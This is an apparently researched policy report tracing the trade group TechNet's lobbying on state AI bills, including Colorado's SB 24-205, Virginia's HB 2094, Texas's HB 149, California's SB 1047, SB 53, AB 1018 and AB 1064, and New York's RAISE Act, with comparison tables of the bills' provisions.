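Colorado's SB 24-205 shared much of its design with Connecticut's bill, and Moore told Albergotti that Maroney was "having a huge impact" there. The Colorado bill required developers and deployers to guard against discrimination in important decisions. Their duties included impact assessments, risk management, technical documentation and giving people a way to seek review of adverse decisions.

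TechNet tried to change Colorado's bill before it passed. The General Assembly's hearing record shows that Ruthie Barko, then TechNet's director for the region, testified in favor of amending it, as did a representative of the governor's technology office. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, the Colorado AFL-CIO and a union representing workers at Google's parent company opposed the bill outright.

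TechNet also wrote to the Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, in April 2024 and to the House sponsors on May 4. These letters are listed in an attachment to a joint industry letter published by AFSA (2024), a trade association for consumer lenders. The joint letter names TechNet alongside Chamber of Progress, the State Privacy and Security Coalition, the Colorado Hospital Association and several payments groups. To support their case in Colorado, the groups cited a news report that Connecticut's bill had died after Lamont's veto threat.

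Other groups went directly to Governor Jared Polis. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked him on May 7 to veto the bill, saying legislators had rushed it through without checking whether existing law left any gaps. Technology organisations warned him about the bill's effect on small businesses, according to The Gazette's *Organizations urge Colorado governor to veto AI bill*.

Polis signed it anyway on May 17. In his signing letter, he worried about the effect on the technology industry and objected that the law regulated the results of using AI even when nobody intended to discriminate. He asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. A House sponsor disagreed, and Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024) called the law's standards "reasonable."

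TechNet failed to prevent the law, but Polis's request for revisions gave every opponent another chance. In October 2024, TechNet presented to the state task force studying the law (TechNet, 2024). The task force later identified several areas that needed clarification, including definitions.

In late April 2025, Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318, a bill to amend the law. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the law, found the amendments inadequate. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he recommended postponing the law if legislators could not fix its main problems before the session ended. The bill failed.

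Polis then called a special session for August. As it opened, a coalition led by a Denver think tank asked legislators to "pause and improve" the law, according to Complete Colorado's *Tech policy coalition urges pause, changes to Colorado AI law* (2025). TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025) made the same appeal, citing the task force's findings and the interest Polis and Weiser had already shown in changes.

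Legislators did not agree on a rewrite and instead moved the start date to the end of June 2026. CCIA (2025) wrote to Polis in support of the delay. A search found no TechNet testimony or letter from the special session.

The delay suited TechNet, and within two months its lobbyist was citing it to New Mexico legislators as a reason for caution. But the governor had asked for changes on the day he signed the law, and the attorney general had recommended a delay three months before it happened. Both were Democrats with their own reasons to want a workable law. TechNet's documented role was adding to the pressure on them. No source found for this report confirms whether the law took effect in June 2026 or whether legislators changed it again.

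### Virginia

HB 2094 would have made Virginia the second state with a broad automated-decision law. According to IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*, developers would have had to disclose the risks and limits of AI used in decisions about education, jobs, finance, health care and legal services. Deployers would have needed a risk management plan or a recognised framework. Baker McKenzie's *Governor Youngkin Nixes Virginia AI Bill* adds that the bill required impact assessments, largely followed Colorado's law and passed by slim margins.

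Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, 2025. He called it "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework," according to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*. He argued that it would especially hurt startups and small businesses, Ogletree reported. In his veto message, he cited existing laws on discrimination and privacy.

Youngkin and TechNet made the same points about small firms and existing law, and TechNet had a registered lobbyist in Virginia. But without a TechNet document on HB 2094, the similarity isn't enough to show that Youngkin got his reasons from TechNet.

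Other groups made the same arguments to him directly. On February 19, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for a veto, saying the state should rely on existing laws and that nobody had properly analysed the bill's effect on smaller businesses. This request is a closer match in content and timing than anything on record from TechNet. The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, wrote the next day, and NetChoice objected that the bill copied the European Union's approach.

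Youngkin may have needed little persuading to veto the bill, since he had already issued his own AI standards for state agencies and their contractors. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Bill* described the veto as consistent with the Trump administration's opposition to regulation, but agreement between a Republican governor and a Republican president is weak evidence of federal pressure.

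Consumer advocates also opposed the bill. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that the bill's loopholes would have left it "almost meaningless in practice." Industry groups were asking Youngkin to veto a bill that privacy advocates thought would barely affect them. The advocates' opposition also left the bill with fewer defenders when it reached his desk, although his stated reasons for the veto were those of business groups.

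### Texas

In Texas, the broad bill, HB 1709, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, did not reach a final vote. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed it in December 2024, then filed a much narrower replacement, HB 149, in March 2025. Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 that June, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The two bills differ most in their requirements for private companies.

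| Subject | HB 1709 as filed | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk AI must take reasonable care to prevent it | Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Impact assessments | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| Risk management policy | Required | Dropped as a duty; following NIST's framework can help a company's defence |
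| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Required of companies using high-risk systems | Required of government agencies and in health care |
| Social scoring, or rating people by their behaviour | Banned | Banned for government only |
| TechNet's stated view | None found | None found |

The most important change was to the discrimination rule. Under HB 1709, a company could have broken the law without intending to discriminate, by failing to take care over a hiring tool that disadvantaged one group. HB 149 requires the state to show intent, and a discriminatory effect alone is not enough. Polis had raised the same concern about unintentional discrimination when he signed Colorado's law.

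HB 149 also comes close to TechNet's published principles. Only the attorney general can enforce it, companies have 60 days to fix a violation, and the law relies on a national standard. TechNet had a director based in Austin throughout, so it probably took some part. But those features were common requests across the industry, and Capriglione made his changes just as federal policy was turning against AI regulation. Comparing the two texts shows how much business gained from the rewrite, but not who obtained the changes.

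## What happened to the bills in California and New York?

In California, TechNet signed joint letters against SB 1047, a frontier-model bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and AB 1064, a 2025 bill on children's chatbots. It also ran advertisements against AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, and asked for changes to SB 53, a frontier-model bill that became law. A search found no TechNet letter, testimony or statement on New York's RAISE Act.

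### TechNet's positions in California

CalMatters lists 88 TechNet positions on California bills and 197 entries for testimony. These totals cover only 2015 to 2018 and 2023 onward. They include every subject, so they don't measure how much of TechNet's work concerned AI. In the table, the positions on the first four bills come from CalMatters, and the rest come from letters, legislative records and TechNet's announcements.

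| Bill | Subject | TechNet's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Safety duties for developers of the largest models | Against | Vetoed |
| SB 892 (2024) | Standards for government purchases of automated decision systems | Against | Not found |
| SB 1288 (2024) | Working group on AI in public schools | For | Not found |
| AB 1831 (2024) | Criminal law on AI-generated sexual images of children | For | Not found |
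| AB 331 (2023) and AB 2930 (2024) | Impact assessments for automated decisions | Not established | Did not pass |
| SB 53 (2025) | Safety disclosures by frontier developers | Against unless amended | Became law |
| AB 1018 (2025–26) | Notices, appeals and assessments for automated decisions | Against | Delayed in 2025, narrowed in 2026; final result not found |
| AB 1064 (2025) | Limits on companion chatbots for children | Against | Not found |

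The two bills TechNet supported would have set up a study group and punished people who misuse AI. The bills it opposed put duties on companies that build, sell or use AI.

### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or models that performed about as well. In the March 2024 version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability," such as making it much easier to create a biological weapon. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, report safety incidents, and certify their safety findings, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. Cloud computing companies would have had to collect information about customers who might train such models. Fines could reach 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour,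 and 30% for repeat violations.

TechNet joined the opposition on March 26 by signing a letter organised by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024). CCIA, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) and four other groups also signed. The signatories wanted federal rules instead. They objected that developers would be liable for harm other people caused with the developers' models, and argued that this would deter companies from releasing open-source models, which anyone can modify. They also said that a model's size was a poor measure of its danger.

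The coalition's most specific complaint was that a developer had to train a model to test it, but could not train it before making the safety determination. The coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22." That overstated the problem, because the coalition's next letter mentions the precautions required of a developer that could not make the determination, which implies that training could go ahead under those precautions.

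Linda Moore told Albergotti that her team had met Wiener. Wiener changed the bill on April 30, replacing the mandatory determination with an optional exemption for models that a developer could show to be safe. In SIIA's *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024), TechNet and nine other groups called this change "a distinction without a difference." They added that some amendments made the bill worse, including one that allowed punitive damages. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

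By summer, opposition extended well beyond trade associations. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that startups were pressing Wiener for changes and that he promised some. OpenAI, a TechNet member, wanted Congress to regulate AI and suggested that companies would leave California. In Fortune (2024), Wiener called the bill "light touch" and the claim that companies would leave a "tired argument," because the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based. Eight members of Congress asked Newsom for a veto. AI researchers split, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in favour and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford against.

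The Assembly amended the bill again in August. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who opposed it, acknowledged that it had been "amended substantially" and made more flexible, but still saw serious problems. In CalChamber's *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024), opponents named two of the concerns that the amendments had touched on, the penalty of perjury and the timing of training. TechNet and its partners had raised both in March. The final bill had other changes, though some may date from before August. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it had a Board of Frontier Models in place of the Frontier Model Division.

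TechNet and 13 other organisations still opposed the bill. On September 6, they asked Newsom to veto it, telling him in CalChamber's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024) that "there was no fixing this bill." Newsom vetoed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes his reasons at length, and they overlap only partly with the coalition's.

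| Issue | TechNet and its co-signers | Newsom |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Cheaper, more efficient models can also cause critical harm | Smaller, specialised models may be just as dangerous |
| What to regulate | Uses of AI, not the technology itself | The bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting |
| State or federal rules | A federal matter | A California-only approach may be justified, especially if Congress does not act |
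| Urgency | The threats do not appear imminent | The state cannot wait for a catastrophe |
| Liability for misuse by others | A central objection | Not raised in the quoted passages |

The first two rows match closely, but they don't show that TechNet persuaded Newsom. He had signalled months earlier that he would veto a bill that overregulated AI, and the coalition quoted his warning about over-regulation to him. The National Venture Capital Association also lobbied him separately, in *Veto Request SB 1047* (2024). TechNet took part from the first coalition letter to the last, but it was one of many signers, and a CalChamber lobbyist signed the letters on the coalition's behalf.

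### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to recommend how to regulate frontier models. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 on their advice. Newsom signed it on September 29, making California the first state to require standardised public safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025).

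| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Specified safeguards before training | Publish and follow a plan of the developer's own design |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
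| Release of a model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Required in the spring 2024 versions | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but only employees who work on safety risks |
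| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The two bills differ most in who judges whether a model is safe enough. Under SB 1047, a developer could have broken the law by releasing a model that was too dangerous. SB 53 mainly punishes a developer for failing to disclose its practices, misleading the public about them or not following them.

TechNet still opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Writing jointly with CalChamber and CCIA, it asked for a 60-day period to fix violations, more flexible incident reporting and stronger protection for trade secrets. It wanted the bill to say that developers have no duties for models that others have substantially modified, and it considered the new whistleblower rules unnecessary. It also joined CCIA in objecting to the bill's focus on large developers. A year earlier, all three groups had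 warned that SB 1047 would hurt small businesses and startups.

The best evidence that opposition changed a California AI bill is the committee's analysis, which attributes a series of cuts to "opposition concerns." Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. They also barred local governments from regulating frontier models. TechNet opposes mandatory audits, and in its letter it acknowledged "meaningful improvements."

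But the analysis doesn't show which opponent won which cut. BSA, Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association also opposed the bill. Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million went against TechNet's stated wishes because it exempted more small developers from the main duties. The final bill also had no period for fixing violations.

TechNet's members disagreed on SB 53. Anthropic supported it, writing that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington." Newsom's role is clearer than any company's or association's, because he vetoed SB 1047 and commissioned the report that shaped SB 53.

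### AB 2930 and AB 1018

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan tried for several years to pass an automated-decision bill. Her 2023 attempt failed amid broad industry opposition (He, *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again*, Politico, 2024). Her 2024 bill, AB 2930, would have required impact assessments and let people know when a tool was helping to make an important decision about them, opt out of it and get an explanation (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2024). A business coalition opposed the bill (CCIA, *CA AB 2930 Coalition Opposition Letter*, 2024), and it did not pass. TechNet's role in the dispute over AB 2930 is not established.

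TechNet was more visible against the third version, AB 1018. It published a coalition letter on its website, CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), and cited it when announcing its advertisements. The coalition asked legislators to:

- cover only systems that fully replace human decision-making;
- exempt businesses with 100 or fewer employees;
- delete the notices to people affected, along with their rights to correct data and appeal;
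- delete outside audits;
- leave enforcement to the attorney general alone;
- override local rules on the same subject.

The first request matches TechNet's published principles and would have greatly narrowed the bill. Some of the coalition's examples were strained. It suggested that the bill might cover a business checking its appointment calendar, although by the coalition's own account the definition was limited to tools derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. Its concern about staffing agencies was more practical. A recruiter's search can return thousands of résumés, and the agency might have had to notify people who never applied for the job.

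By then Bauer-Kahan had already dropped the right to opt out, most of the audit duties for deployers, and enforcement by local agencies. The coalition welcomed some of these changes but continued to oppose the bill.

TechNet's advertisements told viewers that AB 1018 would mean "higher costs for you" and asked them to oppose it. TechNet defended that claim in *Ad substantiation* (2025), arguing that businesses would pass on audit costs, and that a slowdown in the technology industry would widen the state's deficit and make tax rises more likely. The first effect is plausible, but the second depends on the bill slowing a whole industry. Robert Boykin, TechNet's director for California, said in *AB 1018 will Harm Small Businesses, Deter Innovation and Undercut California’s Economy* that the bill "risks devastating small businesses."

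SEIU California, a union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, sponsored the bill. Supporters argued that the federal government's retreat from AI regulation made its protections especially necessary, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018*. The bill passed the Assembly by 50 votes to 16 and cleared two Senate committees, but Bauer-Kahan postponed it to the next year in the final hours of the 2025 session. CalMatters (2025) reported that the delay would allow more time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents. TechNet was one of those opponents and did more than most of those that signed letters, but the need to satisfy the governor gave all of them leverage.

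AB 1018 returned in August 2026 in a much narrower form, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). Opponents still wanted it limited to tools that replace humans. In CalChamber's *Vote No on AB 1018* (2026), they called this the industry's "#1 concern" and warned legislators not to copy Colorado, which had by then replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one, SB 26-189. The bill was awaiting a final Senate vote on August 30, 2026, the date of the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*.

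Legislators did pass a narrower bill on the same subject that summer. SB 947 would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The bill was awaiting Newsom's decision in mid-September. A search found no TechNet position on it.

### AB 1064

Bauer-Kahan's other 2025 bill, AB 1064, restricted companion chatbots for anyone under 18. On August 18, 2025, TechNet joined CalChamber, the cable industry's CalBroadband and the Civil Justice Association of California in signing an opposition letter organised by CCIA (2025). According to the letter, the bill would have barred companies from making companion chatbots intended for children and from knowingly or recklessly using children's personal information to train one.

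The signers' best point was that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot was too vague. It covered any chatbot that gave human-like responses, met a user's "social needs" and sustained a relationship over several conversations. Because the bill did not define social needs, a technical support bot that remembers a customer's last problem might qualify. They asked for an exemption for customer service and other task-specific bots, which would have fixed that problem without weakening the protections for children. They also opposed letting families sue, and argued that banning 16- and 17-year-olds from these products would violate the First Amendment.

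Their estimate of the cost to the state was much weaker. They put the worst case at $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in lost tax revenue. They reached that range by taking forecasts of AI's entire contribution to economic growth and assuming that a bill about children's chatbots would make California miss out on most of it.

We found no source on the bill's final outcome, so we cannot say whether the letter made any difference. In January 2026, TechNet led a letter against SB 300, which would have changed an existing chatbot law, SB 243 (TechNet, 2026). TechNet argued that legislators should first see how SB 243 worked in practice. Newsom had signed several new chatbot bills by mid-September, according to Tobey and colleagues.

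### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train models, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. These developers would have to publish a safety policy describing reasonable protections against critical harm, and could not release a model if their own tests showed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

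The governor of New York can negotiate amendments to a bill after the legislature has passed it. Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53.

- **Who is covered:** the $500 million revenue threshold replaced the test based on spending on training. A company with little revenue could therefore escape the duties on large developers however much it spends on its models. Transformer had given Safe Superintelligence, a research company founded by Ilya Sutskever, as an example of a developer that the earlier test would probably catch.
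- **Overall design:** Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), from an association of New York technology companies, described the signed act as aligned "largely with California's AI law." SB 53 has no ban on releasing dangerous models and much lower fines, but no source found confirms whether New York adopted those terms as well.

TechNet does not appear among the known opponents of New York's RAISE Act. On May 12, 2025, nine signers sent legislative leaders a letter against the bill, published as R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). TechNet did not sign it, but CCIA, NetChoice, BSA, SIIA and Chamber of Progress did, several of which had worked alongside TechNet in California. On the available evidence, other groups led the public campaign. The search for TechNet documents did not cover New York's lobbying filings,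 so TechNet may have lobbied on the bill privately.

In its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025), NetChoice asked Hochul for a veto, arguing that the people who misuse AI should be liable, not its developers. New York venture capitalists also wrote to legislative leaders, in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). The biggest known spender was the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer found that the group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time that July, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025), though the registration does not show which side it took.

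Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, replied that he had given the leading AI companies a draft about a year earlier and a second one before introducing the bill. He said some companies made substantive comments, but California venture capital groups declined to and then tried to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money." Senator Andrew Gounardes, also a sponsor, said he had not seen such intense lobbying since his bill on social media two years earlier.

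Bores also disputed TechNet's argument, which Moore had made to Albergotti, that AI companies were already abiding by their own strong safety commitments, including those they made to the White House. Bores said he wrote the RAISE Act because companies were not keeping those commitments and were releasing models without the right safety checks. Both sponsors agreed with the industry that a federal standard would be better. Bores said that "the optimal version is one that exists."

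Hochul had the most direct control over the final text, and the passage of SB 53 gave her a model the industry could accept. Tech:NYC had said in June that RAISE would "squander" the state's lead in AI, but in December it called the alignment with California "a positive step." TechNet may have helped indirectly, since it was among the groups that pushed to narrow SB 53. But the only provision that was certainly borrowed is the $500 million revenue threshold, and TechNet had opposed that kind of test in California.
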